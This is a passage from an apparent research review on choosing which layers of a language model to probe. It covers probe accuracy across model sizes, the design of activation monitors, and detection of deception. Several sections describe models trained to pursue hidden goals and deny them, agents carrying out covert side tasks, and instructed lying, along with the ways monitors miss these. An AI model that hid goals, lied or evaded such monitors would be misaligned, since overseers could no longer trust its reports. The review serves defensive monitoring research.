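Interference could cause much of the late-layer decline, but no study here has shown how much it causes. In Marín's data, LLaMA-2 13B lost about a third of its separation. If random cross-talk were the only cause, the number of equally strong active features would have to roughly double between the best layer and the last. In Llama 3.2 1B, which lost half, it would have to quadruple. The Pythia-70M results don't show such a steady increase, and the frequent features in Gemma 2 2B multiply too late to start the decline. Lad and colleagues suggest that some late neurons suppress obsolete features, which would reduce interference.

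The interference is more likely to be noise that a linear probe could learn to cancel with more data. This requires some strong new features in the late layers, but no increase in superposition. The growing updates and frequent features in those layers are good candidates. The noise would matter most in small datasets, which many of the published curves rely on.

Researchers could measure how much interference contributes using activations they already have. At each layer, they would record the gap between the two classes' average scores and the spread within each class on held-out texts, dividing both by the typical size of the activations. If the spread grows across layers while the gap stays steady, that would suggest interference, whereas a shrinking gap would suggest one of the other causes. They could then test how much of the noise a probe can cancel by retraining the probes on 500,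 5,000 and 50,000 examples. If accuracy at the last layer catches up with accuracy at the middle layers as the training set grows, the concept was still linearly readable at the last layer, and the probes trained on fewer examples had failed to cancel the noise.

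## How model size changes the best layer

The models that most need monitoring are usually larger than those used to produce most of the depth curves described so far. If the best layer stays at the same relative depth as models grow, researchers can find it with less compute on a small model and use the same relative depth in a large one; otherwise, they have to search for it again in every new model.

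### Truth in seven sizes of one model

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison. Wu and Wei trained linear probes to separate true from false statements in the seven base versions of Qwen2.5, from 0.5B to 72B parameters. The statements come in pairs that differ only in the answer. In one pair, Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army (true) or the United States Marine Corps (false). Each false answer is the true answer for someone else, so individual words are weak evidence of whether a statement is true.

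The probe read the last token of the prompt, which belongs to the chat template and is the same in every example. It was trained on 100,000 labels and tested on statements about kinds of fact that were absent from the training set. Probe error, defined as 1 minus AUROC, was 0.40 to 0.48 at the first layer, which is close to guessing. It reached its minimum between 64% and 80% of the way through each network and then rose again.

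| Model | Dimensions | Best layer | Relative depth | Extra error at the last layer | Error at the best layer (estimate) | Separation lost by the last layer (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 896 | 16 of 24 | 0.67 | 0.084 | 0.26 | 38% |
| 1.5B | 1,536 | 18 of 28 | 0.64 | 0.085 | 0.19 | 32% |
| 3B | 2,048 | 27 of 36 | 0.75 | 0.056 | 0.16 | 21% |
| 7B | 3,584 | 19 of 28 | 0.68 | 0.049 | 0.12 | 18% |
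| 14B | 5,120 | 31 of 48 | 0.65 | 0.022 | 0.10 | 9% |
| 32B | 5,120 | 45 of 64 | 0.70 | 0.025 | 0.08 | 11% |
| 72B | 8,192 | 64 of 80 | 0.80 | 0.018 | 0.06 | 9% |

The estimates come from other results in the same paper. With a million labels, a larger probe that reads every layer had an error of 0.18 on the 0.5B model and 0.056 on the 72B model. The single-layer probe's error was 0.08 higher on the 0.5B model, or about 0.26, and less than 0.005 higher on the 72B model, or about 0.06. The estimates for sizes in between use Wu and Wei's finding that each doubling of model size multiplies the single-layer probe's error by about 0.82. The separations assume that scores in both classes are normally distributed with equal variance.

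The best layer shows no steady trend with model size, although it comes latest in the largest model. The decline in AUROC across later layers is nearly five times smaller at 72B than at 0.5B.

The relative decline also shrinks with model size when measured by separation (d′), but not clearly when measured by error. The share of separation lost between the best layer and the last falls from 38% at 0.5B to 9% at 72B. The extra error at the last layer is about 32% of the best layer's error at 0.5B and 30% at 72B, and it varies between 22% and 45% at the other sizes without a clear trend. The measures differ because, when error is already low, a small loss of separation causes a large relative increase in error. The remaining decline can still matter for monitoring. Under the same assumptions, and with false alarms limited to 1%, a probe on the 72B model would catch about 45% of false statements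 at the best layer and 37% at the last.

Neither a shortage of examples nor the growth of activations is likely to explain why the last layer did worse, because Wu and Wei had 100,000 labels for at most 8,192 weights, standardized the activations and tuned the penalty on the weights. Such a shortage may explain part of the larger falls elsewhere. LLaMA-2 13B, which Marín probed with 600 activations, lost about a third of its separation, while Qwen2.5-14B, which has the same number of dimensions, lost about 9%. The models and concepts differ, but we would expect this gap if small datasets leave a probe unable to cancel noise in the late layers.

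The 0.5B model's loss of 38% needs another explanation. The test used new kinds of fact, so one possibility is that the direction for truth drifted differently for different kinds.

### A peak that moves from the last layers to the first

Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, reports a very different pattern for whether a prompt comes from a test of the model or from real use. In Qwen2.5, the best layer moved from near the end of the 1.5B and 3B models to the very beginning of the 14B and 32B models. It also moved earlier in the largest Gemma 2 model.

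| Family | Size | Relative depth of the peak | AUROC at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| | 1.5B | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| | 3B | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| | 7B | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| | 14B | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| | 32B | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 | 2B | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| | 9B | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| | 27B | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| | 3B | 0.43 | 0.69 |

Manek built each direction from only 203 pairs of prompts, by taking a difference of mean activations at an answer token, such as "A" or "B", at the end of each prompt. To score 400 other prompts, Manek projected every token of a prompt, rather than only an answer token, onto this direction and averaged the results.

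This procedure makes it easy for wording to produce a peak in the first layers. By Manek's numbering, the 14B model's peak is at layer 1 of 48, and the measurement comes before that layer's attention. At that point the residual stream contains only the token embeddings, so a prompt of T tokens scores

(1/T) Σₜ v · e(xₜ),

where v is the direction and e(xₜ) is the embedding of token t. Like Bollepally and colleagues' probe at layer 0, this amounts to a weighted word count. An AUROC of 0.75 at this layer means that test prompts and real prompts use different words.

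The direction contains no information about testing at this layer. If the answer token is always "A" or "B", its embedding depends only on the letter, so a difference of means can only point along the difference between the two letters' embeddings. This arbitrary direction still separates the prompts fairly well, which suggests that their wording differs in many ways. The 32B model's peak is one layer higher, after a single round of attention, so it probably reflects wording too.

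Wu and Wei's probe read a token that was the same in every example, so its accuracy could not have peaked at the embeddings. Their paired statements also removed most single-word clues, which many other datasets still contain. On 14 public safety datasets, Wu and Wei found that classifiers using only words and word pairs scored AUROCs between 0.70 and 1.00.

The peak also moved a long way in depth for a small difference in AUROC. The 3B model's late peak reached 0.792. The 14B model peaked at its first layer with 0.754, so a fall of about 0.04 in the late layers would be enough to move the peak from one end of the network to the other. With 200 prompts of each kind, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.024, so a fall of that size could easily be noise. The Gemma 2 27B result is weaker still, with a highest AUROC of 0.586. That would be about three standard errors above guessing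 for a single layer chosen in advance, but this layer was the best of 46, so its position is weak evidence of which layer is best.

Manek tentatively suggests that larger models may encode the distinction more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt that is available from earlier layers. Embeddings can't contain such a property, since no token has yet received information from any other. A better test would use pairs of prompts with nearly the same words and compare every layer's score with that of a word-count classifier.

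### Hallucination and spelling

The best depths for predicting hallucination follow no single trend. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, asked seven models 500 trivia questions each and trained probes to predict from the activations whether the answer would be wrong. The best layers just before the first answer token were:

| Model | Parameters | Best relative depth |
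|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117M | 0.09 |
| Pythia-160M | 160M | 0.45 |
| Pythia-410M | 410M | 0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4B | 0.47 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | 0.59 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9B | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7B | 0.85 |

Within the Pythia family, the best depth goes from 0.45 to 0, then up to 0.47 and down to 0.25 as size increases, although Roy and colleagues call the variation in best depth systematic. The probes were too weak to locate a peak reliably. Their AUROCs before the first answer token ranged from 0.48 to 0.66, and Pythia-160M answered fewer than 50 questions correctly. The best depth of 0 for Pythia-410M is especially doubtful, because the embedding of the last prompt token contains nothing about the rest of the question. Roy and colleagues say those activations may have been extracted incorrectly.

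The effect of model size is clearer for spelling. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) studied 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model prompts such as 'The last letter of the word "cat" is' and trained probes to read the letter from the activation at the end of the prompt. For comparison, they used a sentence that contained the word without a question about it. They trained and tested the probes on different words, and compared their accuracy with that of predictors that used only simple facts about the word, such as its length.

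The resulting curves have two humps. The first, about 10% of the way through the network, was similar at every model size. For the last letter, accuracy in the first quarter of the network averaged 0.75 and did not change with size. Accuracy rose again past the midpoint, and much more so in larger models. The extra accuracy from asking the question grew with model size on all four tasks that depended on the question, but only in the late layers. This growth also appeared within model families.

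When decoding accuracy has two peaks across a model's layers, the best layer can change sharply with model size even if the information stays in the same layers. Suppose the early peak reaches an accuracy of 0.75 in every model, while the late peak reaches 0.70 in a small model and 0.80 in a large one. The best layer then moves from 10% of the way through the network to somewhere past the midpoint, although accuracy in the early layers is unchanged. Someone comparing only the best layers would probably conclude that the concept had moved, but the full accuracy curves would show that only the late peak had grown.

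In this case the jump would be toward later layers, the opposite of what Manek found for large Qwen2.5 models. The difference fits the training objective, because the letter is what should come next after the prompt. A much smaller study also suggests a shift toward later layers. Raja and Vats (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*, trained probes to tell sentiment, arithmetic and factual prompts apart in three GPT-2 models. They report a peak in the middle layers of the smallest model and in the final layers of the largest. But the smallest model has only six layers, and they place its peak around layers 5 and 6, so this is weak evidence of a shift.

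### Similar computation over more layers

Larger models may perform much the same computation as smaller ones, spread over more layers. If so, the best layer would stay at the same relative depth, and concepts would lose about the same share of their separation between that layer and the last.

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) fitted a linear map from every layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B to every layer of Qwen2.5-14B to test whether the larger model uses its additional layers for new kinds of computation. If it did, those layers should have been hard to predict from the smaller model. Instead, layers at the same relative depth generally matched best.

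Wu and Wei's best layers for the same two models fit this result almost exactly, at relative depths of 0.64 and 0.65, but Manek's peaks for the two sizes are at 0.96 and 0.02. The linear maps don't rule out a shift in one concept, because their error is calculated over the whole activation, and a single concept may account for very little of the variation. But they provide no evidence that the larger model's computation is arranged differently in general.

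Csordás and colleagues also found that the division of labor between earlier and later layers holds in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer at a time for the early part of a text and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping layers in the second half of the network had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz had found a similar pattern in 32-layer models. If later tokens stop using a token's activations at about the same relative depth in models of every size, the training pressure to keep concepts readable should also weaken at about that depth.

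Lombardo and colleagues found a final phase with a fixed number of layers in Qwen2.5 and OLMo2. If that phase determined the best layer, the best layer would be the same number of layers from the end in every model, and therefore at a greater relative depth in deeper ones. In Wu and Wei's results, 8 to 10 layers follow the best layer in the four smaller models, and 16 to 19 follow it in the three larger ones. Relative depth therefore describes these results better than a fixed distance from the end, except perhaps at 72B.

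Between the 1.5B and 14B models, the estimated loss of separation fell from 32% to 9%, but the best relative depth hardly changed, so stretching alone doesn't explain the smaller loss.

### More dimensions

Larger models also have more dimensions, which leaves more room to keep features apart. This gives no reason for the best layer to move, but it could reduce the decline. Suppose a concept has a signal of 1, k other features are active in n dimensions, and the probe also faces noise with variance s² that doesn't depend on n. The separation is then

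d′ = 1/√(s² + k/n).

If s is zero, adding dimensions increases separation at every layer by the same factor, so the share lost between two layers doesn't change. If s is above zero, cross-talk matters less as n grows, and a smaller share is lost. For example, suppose s² is 0.2 and the number of active features doubles from 300 at the best layer to 600 at the last. Separation then falls by 22% with 896 dimensions, as in the 0.5B model, and by 7% with 8,192, as in the 72B model. This assumes that the larger model doesn't activate more features at once.

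Two pairs of Qwen2.5 models help separate the effect of the number of dimensions from that of the number of layers. The 1.5B and 7B models both have 28 layers, but the 7B model has more than twice as many dimensions. Its best layer is only one layer later, and its estimated loss of separation is 18%, compared with 32% for the 1.5B model. The 14B and 32B models both have 5,120 dimensions, but the 32B model has a third more layers and over twice as many parameters. Their losses are about equal, at 9% and 11%. The loss follows the number of dimensions more closely than the number of layers, as we would expect if interference caused it. This finding is tentative because there is only one pair for each comparison. Testing it would require training models that differ only in their number of dimensions.

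### Concepts that small models lack

A larger model may compute a concept that a smaller one doesn't have. A probe would then read a surface cue in the smaller model but could read the concept itself in the larger one. The best layer could jump earlier or later, depending on where the cue and the concept are easiest to read. We would also expect probe scores to improve abruptly at the model size where the concept appears.

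Truth in Qwen2.5 shows neither sign. Wu and Wei found that error fell smoothly with size, and the peak stayed within a fairly narrow range. The decline in AUROC from the best layer to the last shrank as models grew. Larger models have learned more facts, but this alone should make the decline look larger. If a model hasn't learned whether a statement is true, no layer can separate it from its false counterpart, so such statements pull every layer's AUROC toward 0.5 and flatten the curve.

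The spelling results fit this explanation better, since larger models have a late signal that is weak or absent in smaller ones. When a prompt asked for a word's last letter, a probe at the end of the prompt did worse than a probe on the word itself in Qwen3-0.6B, but better in the 14B model Phi-4. Acharya and colleagues leave open whether the late layers compute something new, combine information from several tokens or put existing information into a more readable format. Csordás and colleagues found no evidence that pretrained models use later layers for harder mathematical problems or for questions that require more steps. This is some evidence against new computation as the general explanation.

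### Differences in post-training

Developers usually train a model further after pretraining, for example to follow instructions or reason at length. If this training moves the best layer, models of the same size but with different further training should have different best layers. A comparison across sizes that mixes types of training could then show a trend that isn't caused by size.

*Nine Emotion Centroids* (Radwan, 2026) reports such a difference for valence. For each of nine emotion categories, including a neutral one, Radwan averaged a model's activations over about 50 short texts, then took the first principal component of the nine averages. In standard models, this direction predicted the sentiment of movie reviews best about halfway through the network. In two models trained to reason, its predictions stayed near chance from 50% to 70% of the way through and were best at the last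 layer, even though one model has 7B parameters and the other 32B.

However, the results for Gemma-4-E4B suggested that the first principal component can stop tracking valence while valence remains just as easy to decode. Training a probe on sentiment labels at each layer would show whether valence really is harder to decode in the reasoning models' middle layers.

All seven models in Wu and Wei's comparison were base models, so post-training can't explain the shrinking decline. Post-training does affect probe accuracy, though. With 100,000 labels, probes on the instruction-tuned versions had 0.60 to 0.87 times the error of probes on the base versions. A probe developed on a base model may therefore behave differently on the version people use, even at the same size and layer.

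### Carrying a layer from a small model to a large one

Within the Qwen2.5 family, relative depth is a reasonably good guide to the best layer for decoding truth. In the 1.5B model, the best layer is layer 18, which is 64% of the way through. The same relative depth gives layer 18 in the 7B model, where the best layer is 19, and layer 31 in the 14B model, which is correct. It gives layer 41 instead of 45 in the 32B model, and layer 51 instead of 64 in the 72B model. Using the same layer number in every model would be a serious mistake, since layer 18 is less than a quarter of the way through the 72B model.

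The predicted layer for the 72B model is off by 13 layers, which may or may not matter much. Using the final layer, 16 layers past the best one, adds only 0.018 to the decoding error. Choosing a layer that is too early could add more if the concept is still becoming readable there, so it makes sense to also test several layers after the predicted one.

Boxo and colleagues' deception probes also peaked about two-thirds of the way through models from 1.5B to 14B. A layer found on a small model is therefore a good starting point for a larger one if the family, type of post-training, concept, token and kind of probe are the same. The best layer can change even within the same model if the concept or token changes, as it did in the four results for Llama 3.2 3B. The evidence across families is too inconsistent to justify reusing a layer without searching again.

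## Which layers a monitor should read

A depth curve shows how well probes at each layer separate two sets of labeled texts. A monitor applies one probe to every message a model handles. Nearly all of these messages are harmless, and someone has to deal with each alarm. The monitor's usefulness depends on the layer, but also on which tokens the probe scores, how it combines those scores and what score triggers an alarm.

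### From activations to an alarm

A model computes its activations anyway, so reading them costs little more than running the probe. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks among prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model that reads the same prompts, and the work informed probes that Google has deployed in Gemini. The monitor works in four steps:

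1. Save the activation of every token in the prompt at one fixed layer from the middle of the network.
2. Give each token a score. The simplest design is a linear probe, while others first pass the activation through a small neural network.
3. Pool the token scores into one score for the prompt.
4. Raise an alarm if that score exceeds a threshold.

The pooling rule matters most for long prompts. Suppose each token of a 50-token harmful passage scores 4, and all other tokens score 0 on average. The mean score is 2 in a prompt of 100 tokens but 0.02 in one of 10,000, so a monitor that averages will miss the passage in the long prompt. Taking the highest token score avoids this problem, but when scores are noisy, the maximum rises with the number of tokens. If harmless scores are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the highest averages 2.5 among 100 tokens and 3.9 among 10,000, close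 to the harmful passage's 4. Averaging over a sliding window of ten tokens before taking the maximum cuts the noise to about a third and still gives the passage a score of 4.

Kramár and colleagues chose a version of this windowed rule that weights each token by a learned amount. Earlier designs trained on short prompts had generalized poorly to long ones, and training on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much.

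A developer can hold false alarms at 1% by scoring a large set of harmless texts and setting the threshold at the 99th percentile of their scores. The set has to be large because only the top few scores determine the threshold. With 400 texts, only four score above it, so the true false-alarm rate could easily be half or twice the intended one. Kramár and colleagues instead chose the threshold that minimized a weighted sum of false alarms and misses on validation prompts, giving the most weight to false alarms from ordinary use.

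A monitor can also use two thresholds and have a language model check the prompts that score between them. When Kramár and colleagues passed about 8% of prompts to the language model, the error was lower than for the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars are wide.

### What a small fall in AUROC costs

Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.97 at its best layer and 0.95 at the last. If scores in both classes are normally distributed with equal variance, the separations (d′) are 2.66 and 2.33. A threshold t standard deviations above the average harmless score catches a share Φ(d′ − t) of the harmful texts:

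| False-alarm rate | t | Caught at the best layer | Caught at the last layer | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 92% | 85% | 7% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 63% | 50% | 21% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 33% | 22% | 33% |

Monitors need low false-alarm rates because harmful messages are rare. If 1,000 of a million messages are harmful, a 1% false-alarm rate produces about 10,000 false alarms, and just 6% of all alarms are genuine even when the monitor reads the best layer. At a 0.1% rate, 25% of alarms are genuine at the best layer and 18% at the last layer.

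Two layers with the same AUROC can also catch very different shares of harmful texts if the harmful texts' scores are more spread out at one layer than at the other. At an AUROC of 0.95 and a 1% false-alarm rate, a monitor catches 50% of harmful texts if harmful and harmless scores have the same standard deviation. It catches 75% if the harmful scores have twice the standard deviation of the harmless ones, and only 16% if they have half. Anyone choosing a layer should therefore compare how much each one catches at the false-alarm rate the monitor will use.

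Results from real monitors fit this arithmetic. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognize conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. Their best probe had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on development data, but on test data it caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. They recommend using such probes as a first filter whose alarms lead to further checks.

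Similar AUROCs can also hide a probe's advantage. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) used probes to check each step of an AI agent's work for signs of a hidden side task. On two benchmarks, their best probes had AUROCs of 98.7% and 98.0%, compared with 97.7% and 97.6% for the best language models reading the agent's actions. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, one probe on Qwen3.5-397B flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the side task began than a language-model monitor did.

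Even a low false-alarm rate per step can produce false alarms in a large share of honest episodes, because each episode has many steps. Agents on the first benchmark took about 34 steps per episode. If false alarms were independent across steps, a 1% rate per step would produce at least one false alarm in 29% of honest episodes of that length.

### One layer or several

The monitors that researchers have built or tested read quite different depths:

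| Study | Model | Layers read | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kramár and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | One, near the middle | All prompt tokens |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | Layer 31 of 80 | All tokens in most versions |
| Moustafa and colleagues | Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | One, at 20% or 66% depth | Average over the reply |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | Nine models | Six, from 30% to 90% depth | One token, or the last two turns |

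Kramár and colleagues compared ways of pooling at a fixed layer, so their results are little help in choosing which layer to read. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 by cross-validation, but they did so with an early probe design rather than the attention-weighted one they later preferred. In the same model, the performance of Jalal-Kamali's probe for clarifying questions didn't level off until around layer 36, so a layer that suits one concept may be too early for another.

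The most direct comparison is by Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. Liars' Bench is a collection of several kinds of lies told by open-weight models. Moustafa and colleagues trained logistic probes on other examples of lying, then tested them on four of these kinds. As an upper bound, they also trained probes on half of each test set and scored them on the other half. The AUROCs were:

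| What the model lies about | Transferred probe, 20% depth | Transferred probe, 66% depth | Upper bound, 20% depth | Upper bound, 66% depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fact about itself, such as being an AI | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a question on a hazardous topic | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

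Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the best depth depends on the dataset. Their upper-bound probes suggest a narrower conclusion, because those probes did at least as well at 66% depth on every kind of lie. The deeper layer still contained the information about hazardous topics, but a direction learned from other lies no longer pointed the right way. Reversing the sign of the probe that scored 0.14 would give 0.86, but a developer would need labeled examples of that kind of lie to know to reverse it. The upper-bound probes read a different token, after a follow-up question, which may account for some of the gap.

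A monitor has to catch lies that its developers did not anticipate, so when choosing a layer, how well a probe transfers to new kinds of lies matters more than how well it does on data like its training set. Because the study tested only two depths, it can't show which layer is best for transfer.

Reading several layers avoids having to pick one. Hollinsworth and colleagues used six, at relative depths of 0.30, 0.42, 0.55, 0.67, 0.80 and 0.90. Their simplest monitor averages the results of separate linear probes, one for each layer. They would have dropped any layer whose probe barely learned, but all six passed. They also built two kinds of probe that read all six layers at once. One is a small transformer that attends across tokens and layers, and the other uses averages and covariances of the combined activations.

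On most of the larger models, all these designs had AUROCs within 0.05 of one another. The exception was Kimi K3, where the joint probes reached 0.98 and the averaged linear probes 0.89. The joint probes also read every token of the last two turns and had over a hundred times as many parameters, so this gap doesn't show that reading layers jointly is better. These comparisons also don't show whether reading six layers is better than reading the best single layer.

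How much an average over layers can add depends on how far the probes' errors differ. If six probes each have a separation of d′ and the noise in any two of their scores has a correlation of ρ, their average has a separation of

d′ √(6 / (1 + 5ρ)).

Suppose d′ is 3, so that one probe catches 75% of harmful texts at 1% false alarms. The average of six such probes catches 79% if their errors have a correlation of 0.9, and 95% if the correlation is 0.5. Probes at neighboring layers tend to make similar errors, so it makes sense to spread the layers out, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did. But an average can do worse than its best member. Averaging one of these probes with one that outputs only independent noise of the same size lowers d′ from 3 to 2.1.

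To test whether combining layers helps, researchers would have to compare the average across layers with the best single layer, using the same probe type, tokens and training data for both. They would also have to run the comparison on scenarios they had not used to choose the single layer. Even if the two performed equally well, the average could be safer when the best layer differs between kinds of lies.

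### Choosing tokens along with the layer

A layer that works well for one token can work badly for another, because information from the text reaches different tokens at different depths. McKenzie and colleagues compared six ways of pooling across tokens at the same layer. Three that used all the tokens did best: a plain average, an average weighted toward high-scoring tokens, and one with learned weights. Reading only the last token consistently did poorly. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on context from throughout the text.

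A monitor can also add text to create a better token to read. After each step of an agent's work, Hollinsworth and colleagues added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and filled in the model's answer, once with "No." and once with "Yes." They used the difference between the two probe scores, which removes any bias that the context adds to both. This takes more compute than reading existing activations, because the model has to process the added text. The wording changed a probe's AUROC on the first benchmark by up to 0.33 on the 2B model, but by at most 0.06 on Qwen3.5 models with 9B or more parameters.

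A probe can still fail when it reads the token after a follow-up question. Moustafa and colleagues also trained a probe this way, and its AUROC was 0.55 or lower on all four kinds of lie at both depths. The upper-bound probes read the same kind of token and scored between 0.75 and 1.00, so the information was present, but the first probe's training examples did not teach it to detect that information. Hollinsworth and colleagues used far more varied training data, about 153,000 transcripts of 28 types, and their results on agents were still improving as they added more.

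The number of tokens a monitor reads can matter more than the exact layer. Scherbakov and colleagues found that a probe reading the first 64 tokens generated by Qwen3-8B reached an AUROC of 0.95 only at layers 18 to 27 of 36. With 128 tokens, it reached 0.95 at every layer from 1 to 36. The choice of layer therefore matters most for a monitor that has to react within a sentence or two. The type of token also affected the signal. From layer 7 onward, the concept vectors gave the clearest signal at punctuation marks, followed by function words such as "the", and then content words. The test texts were stories written to express a concept throughout, so a brief lie in a long reply would be harder to catch.

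### What the model represents and what it will say

Detecting deception can mean reading whether the model represents a claim as false, or predicting whether it is about to assert that claim. The final layers are better for predicting the next words than for reading a belief that the next token doesn't reveal.

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, told models to judge statements either honestly or deceptively, answering only "True" or "False". Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right about 97% of simple statements when told to be honest and 10% when told to deceive. Linear probes at the last token before the answer predicted the instructed answer under both instructions, most accurately near layer 14 of 32. In Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, probe accuracy peaked near layer 21 of 42. Long and colleagues infer that the model keeps the truth in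 its middle layers and that later layers switch the answer, but they note that their probes can't prove this.

Long and colleagues trained a separate probe for each instruction, so their results can't show whether the probes decode the truth of the statement or the model's coming answer. Under the deceptive instruction, the instructed answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe that decodes truth can predict the answer perfectly by reversing its sign. Applying the honest-condition probe unchanged to the deceptive condition would distinguish the two possibilities. Its scores would still follow whether the statement was true if it decoded truth, but would reverse if it decoded the coming answer.

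In a true/false task, a model lies when it answers "True" to a false statement or "False" to a true one, so a monitor for lies needs information about both the statement's truth and the model's upcoming answer. A linear probe can't compute the mismatch from two separate directions, as the earlier example with two yes/no facts showed. It can detect the lie only if some layer has already combined them or if another signal indicates lying. The deceptive instruction may provide such a signal. Long and colleagues found that it shifted Llama's activations sharply around layers 10 to 15, while the honest and neutral instructions gave similar activations. However, the instructions also used different words, which could explain some of the shift, and a model that deceives without being told to would not provide this signal.

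Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Nobody could detect these lies from the text, because a model without the goal would give the same denial honestly. For five of the eight models, a probe separated lies from honest denials with an AUROC of 90% to 99.7%.

They also scored the denials without a probe, using the probabilities the model gave to admitting or denying a lie when asked. This method had a median AUROC of 91.3% over the eight models, about the same as the probe's 90.8%, so internal activations had no clear advantage on this test. But on the agent benchmarks, the best probe for each of the three largest models caught more side-task steps at a 1% false-alarm rate than the model's own answer did.

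What a model represents can also depend on its situation. One of the eight models had a hidden goal only when its instructions identified the user as a business customer. With those instructions, the probe caught 94% of false denials at a 2% false-alarm rate. When the instructions identified the user as a free customer, the probe flagged only 2% of denials of the same goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not represent itself as having the goal in that setting. Finding nothing in one setting therefore doesn't establish that the model is safe in another.

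### Monitors that describe activations in words

A probe can detect only the concepts its developers chose in advance. Developers can also train a language model, called an activation oracle, to read activations and describe them or answer questions about them in ordinary text. Hollinsworth and colleagues used activation oracles to investigate one model with a hidden goal, on which their probe's AUROC was only 63%. Together with other tests, the oracles' answers suggested that the probe worked but the model did not represent the goal when it denied having it. After the researchers added an example of the hidden behavior to the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose to 93%.

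Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable, and that tools for doing this are forming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production. Lindsey added that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

A text description is easier to investigate than a single score, but harder to turn into an alarm with a known false-alarm rate. A person or another model has to judge whether each description is alarming, and a description may be plausible but inaccurate. A developer still has to choose which layers and tokens the tool reads, and can test that choice on cases where the right answer is known.

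### A procedure for choosing the layer

No fixed depth is reliable enough to use without testing. The relative depth that worked in a smaller model of the same family is a useful starting guess, but testing every layer takes little compute because one run of the model over the labeled texts provides the activations for all of them. The procedure below is only for choosing a layer to read, since steering may work best at a different one.

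1. **Define the task.** Decide what the monitor should detect, which tokens it can read, how soon it must react and how many false alarms its users can handle.
2. **Hold out whole scenarios.** Related prompts share words and topics, so dividing them at random between training and testing makes every layer look too good. Keep some scenarios for choosing the layer and others for the final test.
3. **Sweep the layers with the final design.** Use the same tokens, pooling and type of probe as the finished monitor. Compare the layers by separation or AUROC, then by the share of harmful texts caught at the intended false-alarm rate.
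4. **Pick the middle of the plateau.** Find the layers that score about as well as the best one, allowing for noise, and take one from the middle of that range.
5. **Set the threshold on realistic traffic.** Use harmless texts that resemble what the monitor will see, including harmless texts that sound dangerous.
6. **Test on different data.** Include new topics, long conversations and attempts to evade the monitor, and compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the words.
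7. **Repeat after a model update.** Test the old probe on the new model, sweep the layers again and reset the threshold.

Tsatsos showed why the plateau is a better guide than the peak. He chose the layer for probes that detect unsafe requests eight times, leaving out a different group of prompts each time. The chosen layer ranged from 12 to 23 in the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, and from 27 to 45 in the 48-layer Qwen2.5-14B. Using the median layer every time gave about the same results as choosing a new one for each group.

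In the same study, a probe threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe requests in one benchmark caught only 19% to 34% in another. At their default threshold, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. The probes beat a classifier that saw only the words by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC on the benchmark that supplied the training prompts, but by as little as 0.03 on the other.

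A model update can change the number of false alarms even if AUROC barely changes. When Tsatsos applied the base models' probes to versions that DeepSeek had trained further, AUROC changed by −0.015 to +0.042 across the two benchmarks. But with the old threshold, the probes now flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless requests that sounded dangerous. A developer could have kept the probe and its layer but would have needed a new threshold.

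## Which layers a steering vector should enter

A steering vector can change what a model writes only if the model already represents the concept at the chosen layer and enough layers remain after it to turn the added vector into different words. Choosing a later layer makes the first condition easier to meet, at least until the concept becomes harder to decode, but leaves fewer layers to process the vector.

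### A formula with two factors

Wang and colleagues, who studied emotions in models that process text, audio and images, wrote these conditions as a product:

effect(l) ∝ max(0, probe(l) − θ) × max(0, L − l − τ)

Here probe(l) is probe accuracy at layer l, and L is the last layer. Steering at layer l has no effect unless probe(l) exceeds θ and more than τ layers remain after it.

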